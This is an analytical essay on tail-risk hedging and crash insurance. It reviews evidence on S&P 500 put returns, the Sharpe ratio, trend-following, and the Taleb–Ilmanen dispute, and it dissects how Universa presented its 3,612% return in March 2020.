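The calculation applies only to people who experience the results one at a time. Someone who reads the odds and decides once would give the 1% chance too much weight, so the same 1992 formulas predict the opposite choice, to buy and to refuse to sell. The stronger preference should show up in option prices, where the long-run evidence mostly goes against Taleb.

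Taleb's argument about institutions is stronger. Gladwell describes the trading floor at First Boston, where Taleb worked in the 1980s. Traders got bonuses for their profits. Colleagues began to look oddly at anyone who had gone some weeks without a profit, and a trader who went some months without one lost the job. A tail buyer's rare payoff will almost never arrive within such a review period. In his 2010 essay on the financial crisis, Taleb calls a bonus that never has to be repaid a "free option". A manager with such a bonus earns the most by postponing the bad year for as long as possible.

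A $100 million fund that earns 5% in 95% of years and loses everything in the other 5% has an average return of −0.25% a year, so its clients would do better with cash. The manager takes a fifth of the profit, or $1 million, in each good year, which comes to about $7.6 million on average over ten years. A manager on the other side of the bet has a positive average return but a 60% chance of earning no performance fee for ten years, and few clients would wait that long.

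Niederhoffer does not fit this account well. He seems to have believed his tests, and he had his own fortune in his trades. Afterwards he mortgaged his house, borrowed from his children and sold his silver collection.

### What a clean record proves

If a seller has a 5% chance of ruin each year, the chance of ten years without ruin is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, and the chance of twenty is 36%. A client would have to watch for 59 years before the chance of such a record fell below 5%.

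Gladwell gives Taleb's version of the problem for ordinary fund managers. If 10,000 managers make or lose money each year by pure chance, and the losers are dropped every year, nine or ten remain with a perfect record after ten years. If the 10,000 sell crash insurance instead, with a 5% chance of ruin each year, about 6,000 have perfect records after ten years. Some of them may be skilled, but an investor can't tell which from their records.

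Suppose a client thinks a seller is equally likely to face no risk of ruin or a 5% risk each year. After ten years without ruin, the client should still see a 37% chance that the seller faces the 5% risk, and after twenty years a 26% chance.

Niederhoffer went back to work after 1997 and nearly failed again in September 2001, when he had sold options on a bet that markets would stay calm. In his office he kept a painting of the *Essex*, a whaling ship that a sperm whale sank in 1820. Cassidy (2007), in *Can Victor Niederhoffer survive another market crisis?*, reports that he acquired it after losing his clients' money. The ship's captain got another ship and lost that one too. "I can't afford to fail a second time," Niederhoffer told Gladwell. In 2005 he wrote that he had made a very successful recovery, which his new funds' record up to then may have supported. He failed again in 2007, according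 to Salmon's *The Third Fall of Victor Niederhoffer*. Salmon concedes that the count in the title is off by one.

A buyer's losing decade is just as hard to interpret. Suppose crash insurance pays thirty times its price. If the chance of a crash is 5% each year, the insurance is a bargain, returning $1.50 per dollar on average, and if the chance is 2%, it is a bad buy, returning 60 cents. Ten years pass without a payoff 60% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. A losing decade is therefore only 1.4 times as likely if the insurance is a bad buy, which makes it very weak evidence. A payoff within the ten years isn't much stronger evidence, since at least one occurs 40% of the time in the first case and 18% in the second. So we can learn little from Empirica's 60% gain in 2000 and its later losses about whether its options were cheap.

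Taleb applied this reasoning to his own industry while Empirica was closing. At a September 2004 seminar, covered in *Hedge Fund Returns* (Kurdas, 2004), he argued that success in managing money is mainly due to chance, an argument that also applies to his own best year.

### The Sharpe ratio

Investors usually compare funds by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of returns. A higher ratio is supposed to mean more reward for each unit of risk. The American stock market's ratio has been roughly 0.4 over the long run.

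Imagine a seller who beats cash by 10 percentage points in 95% of years and trails it by 60 points in the rest. The average is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−60) = 9.5 − 3 = 6.5

and the standard deviation is 15.3, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, about as good as the stock market's. But in a decade without a disaster the average is 10. If the ordinary years vary by about 4 points, the measured ratio is 2.5, which would put the seller among the best funds in the world. Both halves of the ratio are wrong, because the missing disaster would have lowered the average and raised the volatility.

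More data would correct that error but leave another one. The standard deviation counts a surprise gain as just as risky as a surprise loss of the same size. Mirroring the seller's results around their average of 6.5 gives a fund that beats cash by 3 points in 95% of years and by 73 points in the rest. This fund never does worse than cash, yet its standard deviation is still 15.3 and its Sharpe ratio is still 0.43. In a decade without its big year, and with the same ordinary variation, it would show a ratio of 0.75, less than a third of what the seller would show in a decade without a big loss. A client choosing between those two records would pick the seller's fund, which can lose 60%.

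## Forty years of buying crash insurance on US stocks

One fund's record shows little about whether crash insurance is cheap. Option prices can show more, because anyone can add up what buyers paid and what they got back. One-month options on the S&P 500 have traded for every month of the year since August 1987, two months before the index's worst one-day crash. Most studies of the period since then find that buyers did badly, at least until about 2010. But these studies mainly cover puts with strikes a little below the market, and Taleb recommends puts with much lower strikes.

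### Why puts cost more than the formula implies

Option sellers usually charge for more volatility than buyers get. *Understanding Index Option Returns* (Broadie, Chernov and Johannes, 2006) found that from 1987 to 2005, S&P 500 options with strikes at the index's current level had an average implied volatility of 17%, while the index's actual volatility was 15%. The average gap between implied and actual volatility is called the volatility risk premium.

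Volatility affects the price of crash insurance much more, in percentage terms, than the price of other options. In the Black–Scholes formula, raising volatility from 15% to 17% makes a one-month put at the current index level 13% more expensive, and a put 6% out of the money 63% more expensive. If volatility is actually 15%, a buyer who pays the higher price for the second put loses about 39% of the premium on average, even if stocks tend neither to rise nor to fall.

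Puts with strike prices far below the market cost even more than that. Black–Scholes assumes that volatility is constant and that prices never jump. With volatility at 15%, it implies that the index falls 20% in a month less than once in half a million years. The index fell 20% on October 19, 1987. Since then, traders have priced these puts at a higher implied volatility than options with strikes near the market, a pattern called the skew.

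A price above the formula's may be fair, since the formula was wrong about crashes. But sellers may also want more than the average payout, because they lose money when nearly everybody else is losing it too. Dealers, who sell options to the public, have a further reason to charge more, because their hedge can fail when they most need it. They hedge the puts they have sold by selling index futures as the market falls. Dew-Becker and Giglio (2023), in *Risk Preferences Implied by Synthetic Options*, note that futures traded as much as 20% below the index during the 1987 crash. A dealer selling futures at that discount would have taken a very large loss on the hedge.

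### What buyers earned

Even a fairly priced put should lose money on average, because it is a bet against stocks, which tend to rise. Coval and Shumway (2001), in *Expected Option Returns*, removed this effect by studying straddles, which combine a put and a call with the same strike and so gain from a large move in either direction. They chose the proportions of puts and calls so that the straddles had no exposure to the market's direction. These straddles lost about 3% a week on average.

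Broadie and colleagues calculated the returns on one-month options on S&P 500 futures over 215 months. They assumed that an investor bought a new put every month and held it until it expired.

| Period | Average monthly return, puts 6% out of the money | Average monthly return, puts at the current index level |
|---|---|---|
| August 1987 to June 2005 | −57% | −30% |
| January 1988 to June 2005, without the 1987 crash | −65% | −34% |
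| January 1995 to September 2000 | −86% | −51% |
| October 2000 to February 2003 | +67% | +48% |

Over the whole period, a dollar spent on the cheaper puts returned 43 cents on average. At an implied volatility of 17%, such a put costs about 0.24% of the index, so insuring a whole portfolio would have cost about 2.8% a year in premiums and lost roughly 1.6% a year after payouts. The true figures are higher because of the skew.

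The returns also varied enormously between periods. Buyers lost nearly everything in the late 1990s and made large profits while the dot-com bubble deflated. Empirica, which mostly held options on single stocks, lost money in much of that second period.

### How much of the loss is ordinary risk

To find out how unusual these losses were, Broadie and colleagues simulated 25,000 215-month histories in which Black–Scholes was exactly right. They set volatility at 15% and let stocks earn 5.4% a year more than cash, as in the real data. In these histories, puts 6% out of the money lost 21% a month on average, only because they were bets against a rising market.

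The average monthly return varied widely with luck, from a 65% loss to a 28% gain in the middle 90% of simulated histories. The loss was at least as large as the real one, 57%, in 8% of histories, or in 24% when the simulation let volatility vary. So the largest losses in the record, which earlier studies had treated as the clearest sign of overpricing, could have been due to bad luck.

The straddle results were clearer because straddle returns depend much less on the market's direction. The straddles lost 15.7% a month, while the simulations predicted a small gain, and almost none of the simulated histories had a loss that large. Options near the current index level were therefore more expensive than these simple models could explain.

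Broadie and colleagues then added sudden jumps in the index to the model. From the index's history, they estimated about 0.9 jumps a year with an average fall of 3.25%, and a fall of 15% or more about once in twenty years. Investors who strongly dislike risk would price options as if jumps came 1.5 times a year with an average fall of 6.9%. At those prices, straddles would lose 11.1% a month, about 70% of the actual loss, and chance could account for the rest. The results were similar if investors were instead unsure how often jumps happen and how large they are, and charged for that uncertainty.

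These results suggest that buyers may have paid an ordinary price for getting rid of crash risk. They still lost money on average, and whether the loss was worthwhile depends on what the puts did for the rest of their portfolios.

### The peso problem

A sample that lacks a rare event gives the wrong average, which economists call the peso problem. In the early 1970s, the Mexican peso had a fixed exchange rate with the dollar, but it traded at a lower price in contracts for future delivery. Betting on a devaluation looked like a mistake year after year, until the government devalued in 1976. Similarly, the results from a calm decade may make buying puts look foolish and selling them look clever.

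A sample can also contain too many crashes. Dew-Becker and Giglio list the five worst market falls over 21 trading days since 1926, which ranged from 29% to 41%. Three of them, in 1987, 2008 and 2020, came in the 36 years for which they had option prices, which make up only 37% of the period. If the five had been spread at random, three or more would have landed in those years about 27% of the time, so the imbalance could easily be chance. But it does not suggest that the option record has too few crashes. One could still object that the worst crash has yet to happen.

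The lower a put's strike, the more data it takes to judge whether it was overpriced. The simulations of Broadie and colleagues imply a standard error of about 28 percentage points for the average monthly return after 18 years. It would take about 45 years of data, almost the length of the current record, to separate a true average of −57% from the −21% of a fairly priced put by two standard errors. Puts that pay only in a crash like that of 1987 would need far more data, because most decades contain no payoff.

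### Ilmanen against Taleb, point by point

The exchange between Antti Ilmanen and Taleb was largely about this problem. In the 2012 article that Taleb attacked, Ilmanen reviewed the research on insurance-like and lottery-like investments and concluded that selling either had made money over the long run, while buying them had done poorly.

In his 2013 letter to the editor, Taleb objected that Ilmanen's data left out October 1987, the most important month in the record. He compared omitting that month and the losses on bank loans to calling the twentieth century peaceful after excluding both world wars. Ilmanen replied that all the option indices available to him began a few years after 1987. He was unsure whether this was a coincidence or whether somebody had picked a commercially convenient starting date, and he conceded that Taleb might have a point. Including 1987 makes little difference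 for puts near the market. As the table above shows, it improves their average return from −65% to −57%, which is still a large loss.

Taleb had argued that it would take two thousand years of data to call selling far out-of-the-money options safe. Ilmanen said that some of the examples behind this figure were too extreme to be useful, and that we do know something about events that have never happened.

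Taleb's reasoning is strongest as advice about selling crash insurance. He compared it to airport security, which screens passengers without evidence that any of them is a terrorist, because missing one would do so much harm. A seller who could be ruined should be equally cautious. A buyer can lose only the premium, but can lose it every month, so the same reasoning doesn't justify buying at any price.

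Taleb counts bank lending as tail selling, and complained that Ilmanen had ignored it. The International Monetary Fund put the losses of 2008 at more than $5 trillion, which Taleb said would wipe out every gain that anyone had ever made from selling tails. He gave no estimate of those gains. Ilmanen pointed out that he had chosen examples of tail selling with particularly large losses in 2008 and had never called it safe. Taleb's comparison shows how dangerous tail selling can be, but the fact that banks charged too little for mortgages isn't evidence that sellers of index puts charged too little.

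**Average volatility.** Ilmanen had published a chart comparing implied with actual volatility. Taleb objected that the payoff on the contracts behind the VIX, the best-known index of implied volatility, depends roughly on volatility squared. Suppose a buyer pays for volatility of 10% in each of two periods and gets 4% in one and 15% in the other. The average is 9.5%, which looks like a small loss. But the squares, 16 and 225, average 120.5, and the buyer paid for only 100 (10 squared), so the buyer gains. Ilmanen accepted the point and said it affected only that chart.

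Taleb objected that the VIX mostly measures options near the current price, which both men thought too expensive. Ilmanen agreed that the VIX is a poor guide to the tails, but said nearly all the research finds puts far below the market even more expensive. These puts have had higher implied volatilities than options near the market since 1987, and their buyers have earned very negative returns. Ilmanen asked at what price such options would become a bad deal, because Taleb's letter had not named one. Ilmanen added that if the options cost nothing in the long run, their owners should worry about whether the sellers could pay.

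Ilmanen counted the empirical studies as "all to none" against Taleb, who had cited the crashes of 1987 and 2008 but no long record that included the quiet years. That count is fair for the options these studies cover. Broadie and colleagues stopped at puts 6% out of the money because too many prices were missing further out. Their data show that buyers of such puts lost heavily before 2005, and that options with strike prices near the market level cost more than simple models could explain. The data don't settle whether the puts 6% out of the money were overpriced, and they include almost nothing on the options Taleb prefers, which are further out. Taleb was right that the studies could not show whether those options were cheap, but he then assumed that they were.

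### The premium since 2010

By the time of this exchange, the options market had probably already changed. *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium* (Dew-Becker and Giglio, 2025) examined whether monthly S&P 500 options lost more between 1987 and 2022 than their exposure to the stock market would explain. They did until about 2010, but the excess loss then shrank to roughly nothing. For puts 5% out of the money, it was zero overall from March 2009 to December 2022, a period that includes the Covid crash.

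They also calculated the returns on imitation puts back to 1926. An investor can imitate a put by selling the market short, selling more as it falls and buying back as it rises. In the five worst falls, a position imitating a put 5% out of the money gained between 17% and 31% of the amount insured, somewhat less than a perfect put would have. Over the century, the imitations lost no more than their market exposure would explain. Hardly anyone could have traded this way, because the costs were too high. But the result suggests that ordinary shareholders never demanded much extra return for bearing the risk of crashes, and that the high price of real puts came from the options market.

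Dealers were probably the reason. The public could buy options much more easily than it could sell them, so dealers had to hold the other side and charged for the risk. After the financial crisis, their net exposure to S&P 500 options went from consistently negative to zero or positive. Hedging had also become far cheaper, as the cost of trading index futures fell by a factor of about 100 between 1982 and 2022. In the 2008 crash, the gap between futures and the index never exceeded about 5%.

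The volatility fund Capstone reaches a similar conclusion in *The curious case of the missing volatility risk premium*, which finds that the short-term premium on the S&P 500 has averaged zero since the Covid crash. By contrast, *Systematic Variance Risk Everywhere in Equity Option Markets* (Dickerson, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) finds that buyers still pay for protection against volatility across index, stock and fund options. Both findings could be right, because Dew-Becker and Giglio also find that this protection has a cost, but that the cost no longer exceeds what its tendency to pay off when stocks fall would justify.

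*The term structure of the price of variance risk* finds that insurance against volatility is most expensive over short horizons, and that the difference grows in times of stress. Someone who buys a new one-month put every month therefore buys the most expensive kind, and pays the most for it just after a crash.

### Trend-following instead of puts

Trend-followers buy whatever has risen in recent months and sell short whatever has fallen, usually across stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities. An investor can imitate a put in a similar way, by selling as the market falls and buying as it rises. Unlike someone who buys a put, a trend-follower pays no premium and has no contract that guarantees a payout.

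Trend-following protects better against a slow decline than against a sudden crash. Suppose a trend-follower's signal looks back over about six months, and stocks that have been rising 1% a month start to fall 3% a month. Under a formula in *Tail Risk Management with Puts and Trend Following* (Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji, 2026), the signal turns negative after 6 × ln(1 + 1/3), or 1.7 months. The market has lost about 5% by then, and the trend-follower profits from the rest of the decline. But if the market falls 30% in a few days, the trend-follower still owns stocks at the start, takes much of the loss, and may sell short just before prices recover.

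A slow decline causes the opposite problem for a buyer of one-month puts. If the index falls 3% a month for nine months, it loses 24%, yet every put bought 5% out of the money expires worthless, because each new strike is set 5% below an index that has already fallen. A one-year put bought at the start, also 5% out of the money, would be worth 19% of the initial index level. Real declines are less smooth. Monthly puts did very well in the long fall after 2000, probably because much of it came in bursts.

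AQR, which manages trend-following funds, published two comparisons in 2020. *An AQR warning and a 3,612 % return* (Potter, Peterseil and Galouchko) describes one that used several decades of data and looked at bad periods lasting from a week to ten years. Out-of-the-money puts did best in short crises, but because of their cost, trend-following did better in bad periods longer than about three years. Taleb dismissed the comparison with his own approach, likening it to comparing boxed wine with Bordeaux.

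In the other paper, *Tail Risk Hedging*, AQR asked what each kind of protection costs on average and how reliably it works in a crash. It found some truth in the common view that puts cost more and protect better, but preferred trend-following. Michael Edesess, an economist who writes for Advisor Perspectives, objected that the paper's main example was one-month puts 5% out of the money, and that even the alternatives it considered were no more than 20% out of the money. He thought these puts were an expensive and unsuitable stand-in for a fund like Universa, and noted that AQR had a strong incentive to favour the strategies it sells.

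The crashes of 2020 and 2022 tested both approaches. In 2020, the S&P 500 fell 34% in five weeks. Dubach's *Long Volatility Premium* reports that puts returned over 42% in that crash, while Potter and colleagues report that many rule-based defensive strategies misfired. In 2022, stocks and bonds fell together over most of the year. AQR's *Should Your Portfolio Protection Work Fast or Slow?* found that some option strategies made money that year, though often disappointingly little, while trend-following generally had very strong returns. The 7 Circles' *Tail Protection Fast or Slow?*, a summary of that research, adds that long declines are more typical of market history. They also do more damage to an investor with a target several years away, so AQR gives them more weight.

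Two episodes are too few to show which kind of crash to expect. Most such studies use data since 1980, which contain only a handful of severe falls (AdvisorAnalyst, *Which Defensive Investment Strategies Actually Work?*, 2026). *The Best Defensive Strategies* (Baltussen, Martens and van der Linden, 2026) therefore uses 220 years of monthly data from around the world, starting in 1800. Shares chosen for their defensive qualities reduced losses somewhat. Trend-following and a strategy called Defensive Absolute Return gave more robust protection, and the two worked well together.

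This is the best evidence that trend-following's success was not just luck in a few modern crises, though nobody could have traded so cheaply or so widely in 1850. Puts can't be compared over the same two centuries, because exchanges have listed index options only since the 1980s.

Investors can also combine puts with trend-following. In simulations by Noguer i Alonso and Al-Fallouji, mixtures of the two reduced the average loss in the worst outcomes more than either did alone. The simulations use invented markets and a simplified option price, so they support combining the two but do not show how much of each to hold.

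### Whether puts have raised growth

A hedge that loses money on average raises a portfolio's growth only if its payout, measured against what the rest of the portfolio is worth at the time, averages more than the hedge cost. One-month puts 6% out of the money did not meet this condition between 1987 and 2005. They typically pay when stocks are down about 10%, so they would have had to return about 90 cents per dollar spent, but they returned 43 cents. Even if every payout had come after a 30% crash, they would have needed to return 70 cents.

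A fairly priced put would have failed too, since it returned 79 cents in the Black–Scholes simulations. For someone who owns only stocks, buying fair puts is much like owning fewer stocks, which meant slower growth over that period. An investor can avoid this by buying more stocks to offset the put's exposure to the market. Dubach describes a backtest by Patrick Causley of One River Asset Management in which a combination of this kind returned more than the S&P 500 over 40 years and had smaller worst losses. This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Broadie and colleagues that puts hedged in this way lost between 0.6% and 1.3% a month up to 2005. If the excess cost has disappeared since 2010, such a strategy should have done much better since then.

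Puts with strike prices much further below the market have done better, but there is less evidence on them. Edesess tested a portfolio that invested 3.33% in two-year puts about 60% out of the money every January and the rest in the S&P 500.

| Period | With puts, per year | S&P 500, per year | 60% stocks, 40% bonds, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 to December 2019 | 8.9% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
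| January 2006 to May 2020 | 9.4% | 8.2% | 7.0% |

From November 2007 to February 2009, the portfolio with puts lost 32% and the index lost 52%. Up to the end of 2019, the puts had barely reduced growth and had greatly reduced the worst loss, which is roughly what Taleb and Spitznagel claim for such a hedge. The portfolio with puts also compares well with stocks and bonds. But Potter and colleagues report that Nicolas Rabener of FactorResearch found that actual tail-risk funds had about the same return relative to risk, and about the same worst losses, as short-term bonds between 2007 and 2020.

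Even in the financial crisis, the index never fell 60% below its January level, so every one of these puts would have expired worthless. All the profit came from selling them before they expired, while other investors' fear had raised their price. In February and March 2020, the puts gained about ten times what they had cost, and the portfolio rose 13.5% while the index lost 20.9%.

Edesess's rule rebalances only in January. In January 2009 the financial crisis was still going on, so the rule sold the puts at a high price and bought cheap stocks. The test ends in May 2020, but by the end of December the S&P 500 was well above where it had started the year, and the puts had probably lost nearly all their value. If the test had run to the next rebalancing date, it would probably have shown the portfolio with puts slightly behind the index again.

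Frequent rebalancing would have captured the 2020 gain but cost more in calm years. Edesess calculates that an investor who restored the 3.33% every quarter could lose up to four times that amount in a year. Rebalancing could also mean buying puts when they were expensive. Potter and colleagues report that in the spring of 2020, after the market had recovered more than a quarter from its low, puts on the S&P 500 still cost far more than before the crash. An investor who bought a new put as soon as the old one paid off would have spent much of the profit on it.

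## Universa's 4,144% quarter

Tests with published option prices, like Edesess's, cannot show what a specialist fund earns, because the fund chooses its own options, decides when to cash them in and may sell other options to help pay for them. The best-known specialist is Spitznagel's firm, Universa Investments, which Taleb advises. Bloomberg's *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020) reported that Spitznagel wrote to clients in April 2020 that Universa's tail hedge had returned 3,612% in March, the month of the Covid crash, and 4,144% since the start of the year.

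The letter also gave results for a model portfolio with 3.33% in Universa and 96.67% in the S&P 500. The portfolio gained 0.4% in March, when the index lost 12.4%. Since March 2008, when the record starts, it had grown by 11.5% a year, compared with 7.9% for the index alone.

The headline returns can't be returns on the 3.33% stake, because a 3,612% gain on that stake would have more than doubled the whole portfolio in March.

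### The base behind each percentage

Suppose a client had $100 million in the model portfolio. The $96.67 million in the index lost about $12 million in March. The whole portfolio gained $0.4 million, so the hedge must have gained about $12.4 million. The hedge's percentage return depends on the amount that gain is divided by.

| Base | Size | Return in March |
|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | $100 million | 12.4% |
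| Stake in the model portfolio | $3.33 million | 372% |
| Base that gives the headline figure | $0.34 million | 3,612% |

The headline figure therefore uses a base about a tenth the size of the stake. Universa calls this base "required invested capital", meaning the capital needed to put on the positions, according to Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* (April 2023). The news site Nordot adds that Universa measured it at the start of the year.

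Aaron Brown explains the gap in Bloomberg Opinion's *Those Astronomical Returns Aren't What They Seem*. Clients have to keep paying for protection, because the options use up the 3.33%. Brown estimates that this amount lasts about 15 months without a crash, and that clients typically pay in about a tenth of it at a time, or six weeks' premium. He compares the headline return to the payout on a $250,000 house insured for $100 a month. If the house burned down, nobody would call the payout a 249,900% return on the last premium.

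Universa gave its assets at the time as roughly $6 billion, but its regulatory filing defines assets as the amount of stock-market risk that clients want to protect, so it handles far less money than that. Many people misread the 3,612% return as a gain on the full $6 billion, which would have been $217 billion. If every client had held the model portfolio's hedge, the gain would have been 12.4% of $6 billion, or about $740 million.

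The letter also includes a figure of 239%, which remains unexplained. ValueWalk's *When a 4,000% Return is a Mirage* describes it as the March return on total invested capital, while Nordot describes it as the return since the fund began. If ValueWalk is right, the return was calculated on about 5.2% of the portfolio, which matches neither the stake nor the required capital. If Nordot is right, the figure cannot be compared with the March return.

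### The quarter as a whole

The two headline returns also don't establish how much the hedge made before March. January and February brought in 532% of the starting capital if Universa added up each month's gains on that same capital, but only 14% if it compounded them. Adding seems more likely, since Nordot describes a base fixed at the start of the year and Business Insider reported that Spitznagel had called February a "great month".

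On that reading, the hedge earned about 14% of the portfolio's value over the quarter. The S&P 500 lost 20.0%, according to the fund manager Hayden Capital (2020), so the model portfolio lost about 5%. If Universa compounded its returns instead, the loss was nearer 8%. Either loss is much smaller than 20%, but the 0.4% gain was for March alone.

Institutional Investor printed a more flattering comparison, in which the model portfolio had returned 16.2% since the end of 2019 and the index 4.5%. *Nassim Taleb — and Universa — Versus the World* (Segal, 2020) repeated it that September. The index cannot have gained 4.5% in the first quarter of 2020, because it lost a fifth of its value. The figures make sense as yearly rates since the end of 2018. Counting dividends, the S&P 500 returned 31.5% in 2019 and lost 19.6% in the first quarter of 2020, which is a gain of 5.7% over fifteen months, or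 4.5% a year.

At 16.2% a year, the model portfolio gained about 21% over those fifteen months. If it lost 5% in the last three, it gained about 27% in 2019, when the index gained 31.5%. Losing the whole 3.33% stake in 2019 would have produced the same result. Someone who had heard Universa's sales pitch told Bloomberg in 2023 that the firm puts the average annual cost of its insurance at 1.7% of the protected portfolio, so 2019 was probably an expensive year.

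### Twelve years of growth

Long-run returns are a better measure of the hedge than any single month. $100 invested in the index in March 2008 grew 7.9% a year to $251 by the end of March 2020, while $100 in the model portfolio grew to $372.

Part of that lead already existed in 2018. *How A Fund Betting On "The End Of The World" Outperformed* reports that Spitznagel told clients that year that the model portfolio had grown by 12.3% a year over ten years, and the index by 9.7%. At those rates, $100 grows to $319 in the portfolio and $252 in the index. So the index investor earned nothing from February 2018 to March 2020, while the hedged investor gained another 17%.

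The hedged portfolio was about 26% ahead in February 2018, roughly the same at the end of 2019, and 49% ahead after the first quarter of 2020. Most of the 26% lead must have come from 2008. Brown estimated that gains from the 2008 crash paid for about twenty years of premiums, and gains from March 2020 for about five.

He estimated that, outside the crash months of October 2008 and March 2020, the hedge lost an average of 0.22% of the portfolio a month, or 2.6% a year, well above the 1.7% in Universa's pitch. By his reckoning, a client who joined in 2008 had paid a little over twelve years of premiums and collected about twenty-five years' worth, or roughly $2 for each dollar spent. Buyers of simple one-month puts 6% out of the money got back 43 cents per dollar between 1987 and 2005.

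Universa's own averages look similar, although they measure returns on capital rather than on premiums. Spitznagel's 2020 letter gave an average return of 76% a year on invested capital since March 2008, after fees, according to *"Black Swan" Hedge Fund Advised By Nassim Taleb Returns 3,612% In March* (2020). Segal had an audited statement from a source close to the firm, which gave an average of 105.2% a year from 2008 to 2019 across all the funds that follow the strategy. The second figure is higher even though it leaves out the Covid crash. It starts two months earlier and covers more funds, but no source explains the difference.

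Averages like these do not show how a client's money grows. A hedge that lost 60% of its stake in each of eleven years and gained 1,572% in the twelfth would have an average return of 76%. A client who put in only $1 at the start would have almost nothing left, while one who put in a fresh dollar every year would have made about $9 on $12. Universa has the second client in mind, since the hedge works only if somebody keeps paying for it.

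### The quarrel of 2023

Universa's way of presenting returns caused a public dispute in early 2023. In a letter to clients that January, Spitznagel wrote that a portfolio with 2% in Universa and the rest in the S&P 500 would have grown by an average of 11.8% a year over the firm's fifteen years, compared with 9.6% for the index alone. He wrote that this was equivalent to putting the 2% into "an annuity paying 114% per year".

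Derek Kaufman, formerly head of fixed income at the hedge fund Citadel, wrote on Twitter that "None of what they are saying makes sense". Boaz Weinstein, whose firm Saba Capital sells its own form of tail protection, challenged readers to name another fund that calculated its returns on the premiums it had spent over some period instead of on its assets. Cliff Asness of AQR, a long-standing critic of Taleb, shared Weinstein's complaint with his 110,000 followers.

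The annuity figure is roughly the extra growth divided by the size of the stake. In the 2023 letter, 2.2 percentage points divided by 2% gives 110%, close to the 114% that Spitznagel quoted. The 2018 letter also gave an annuity figure, 76%, based on 2.6 points of extra growth and a 3.33% stake. In 2020 the figure was 102%.

The result depends heavily on how large a stake the calculation assumes. With the older 3.33% stake, the same 2.2 points would have been a 66% return. A larger stake might also have added more growth, so the letters aren't directly comparable, and subtracting one from the next doesn't show how clients did between 2020 and 2022. The calculation also assumes that the client moves money between Universa and the index every quarter, topping up the hedge after losses and buying stocks after gains. A client who didn't do that would have had a different result. Results also differ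 between clients because Universa tailors its hedges, and another client's letter gave 79% instead of 114%.

Bloomberg asked eight current and former managers of tail-risk funds about Universa's method. Seven said they used a more conventional method, although several thought it did not suit such funds. The eighth reported a figure like Universa's, but alongside the return on the client's whole portfolio. Jerry Haworth of 36 South Capital Advisors, who had hedged tail risks for 22 years, said no fund should pick out its best period to market itself.

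Brandon Yarckin, Universa's chief operating officer, defended the method with an example. A client protects $1 billion of shares with $5 million of capital in January 2020. The capital returns 4,000% in March and grows to $205 million, and the client withdraws $200 million. The client then loses the remaining $5 million as the market recovers. The client has made $195 million, but the standard method, which compounds the returns of successive periods, gives a return of −100% for the year because the last period lost everything that was left.

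Yarckin is right that the standard method fails here, but dividing the $195 million by the $1 billion is another alternative to dividing by $5 million. It gives 19.5%, which treats the withdrawal properly and shows the client how much the hedge added to the portfolio. Spitznagel himself says this is the measure that matters, and Brown recommends it.

The more serious complaint is that some tail-risk funds change the base to suit the result. ValueWalk reports that they divide their gains by the premium they paid and their losses by the much larger amount they protect. Universa's two best-known numbers also mix the bases, because its 3,612% gain in March 2020 is measured against premium and its 1.7% annual cost against the protected portfolio. Measured against the protected portfolio, the gain was about 12.4%, which is still impressive and lets a client work out how often a crash has to come.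 A payoff that size covers about seven years of premiums at Universa's cost figure, or five at Brown's. Alex Dancy, whose firm invests solely with Universa, tells clients to hope for a payoff every five or seven years.

Universa's earlier headline returns were also calculated on different bases. Worth's *The Goat Whisperer* reports that Universa was up 120% in 2008, when the S&P 500 lost 37%. A return of 120% on a 3.33% stake would have added only 4% to the portfolio, far too little to produce the lead in the letters, so the 120% must have been calculated on a much larger base. In August 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Universa had made about $1 billion, or 20%, in a day, which implies a base of $5 billion. CAIA's *Billion Dollar Claim from Black Swan Fund* called this claim remarkable. If the base was the shares that clients were protecting, the hedge would have made more in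 that one day, when the index closed about 4% lower, than in the whole of March 2020.

### Other tail-risk funds in March 2020

LongTail Alpha, a Californian firm founded by a former manager at the bond investor Pimco, was clearer about what its returns were measured against. Bloomberg's *Another Tail Risk Hedge Fund Had Eye-Popping Returns in March* (2020) reports that the firm's OneTail fund returned 929% on the premium invested, or 157% including the cash that clients held in reserve. A second fund, TwoTail, which also tries to earn steady profits, gained 64.8% in March but only 45% over the quarter, so it must have lost about 12% in January and February, even though stocks had begun to fall sharply in late February.

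Universa's letter included a comparison with the CBOE Eurekahedge Tail Risk index, which tracks the average return of tail-risk funds. A portfolio with 3.33% in that index and the rest in the S&P 500 lost 11.4% in March, so the tail-risk index must have gained roughly 18%.

The hedges can be compared by the share of a portfolio that each would have needed to cancel the 12.4% fall in stocks. For a hedge that returns r percent, that share is 12.4 / (12.4 + r).

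| Hedge | Return in March 2020 | Share of portfolio needed |
|---|---|---|
| Universa, on the model stake | 372% | 3% |
| LongTail's OneTail, with reserve cash | 157% | 7% |
| LongTail's TwoTail | 64.8% | 16% |
| Eurekahedge Tail Risk index | about 18% | 41% |

Universa needed the least capital by a wide margin. But a fund can reduce the capital it needs by holding less cash next to the same options, so a small share does not show that the protection was cheap. That depends on what each hedge lost in the quiet years before. The letter gives some evidence on this for the average tail-risk fund. Over the fifteen months from the end of 2018, if that is the right starting date, the portfolio with 3.33% in the Eurekahedge index grew by 5.2% a year, compared with 4.5% for the S&P 500 and 16.2% for the portfolio with Universa.

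That comparison favors Universa because it gives every fund the same 3.33%, and an investor who chose a less concentrated fund would presumably have bought more of it. Spitznagel had allowed for this in the 2018 letter by giving 25% of the portfolio to each conventional alternative, such as Treasury bonds, gold or a basket of hedge funds. All of them lowered the portfolio's growth over the ten years, which was likely because a quarter of the money had been moved out of stocks that returned 9.7% a year.

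Small investors cannot invest in Universa, whose clients are mostly wealthy individuals and family offices, the firms that manage a single family's money. They can buy exchange-traded products that hold VIX futures, which gain when implied volatility rises. These products usually suffer heavy, steady losses, because the futures tend to be priced above the current level of the VIX and lose the difference as they near expiry. Dubach reports that several popular tail-risk strategies, including short-dated VIX futures, did worse than cash by 3.55 percentage points. Rabener found slightly better results for tail-risk funds as a group, which did about as well as short-term bonds from 2007 to 2020, but this doesn't suggest that Universa's results were typical.

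### A slow decline and some short sell-offs

Stocks declined slowly in 2022 and were not volatile enough for most tail-risk strategies to pay out. Universa says it aims for a large payoff only in the worst sell-offs. But its clients were paying for the hedge in a year when their shares lost money, as Empirica's clients had been in 2002.

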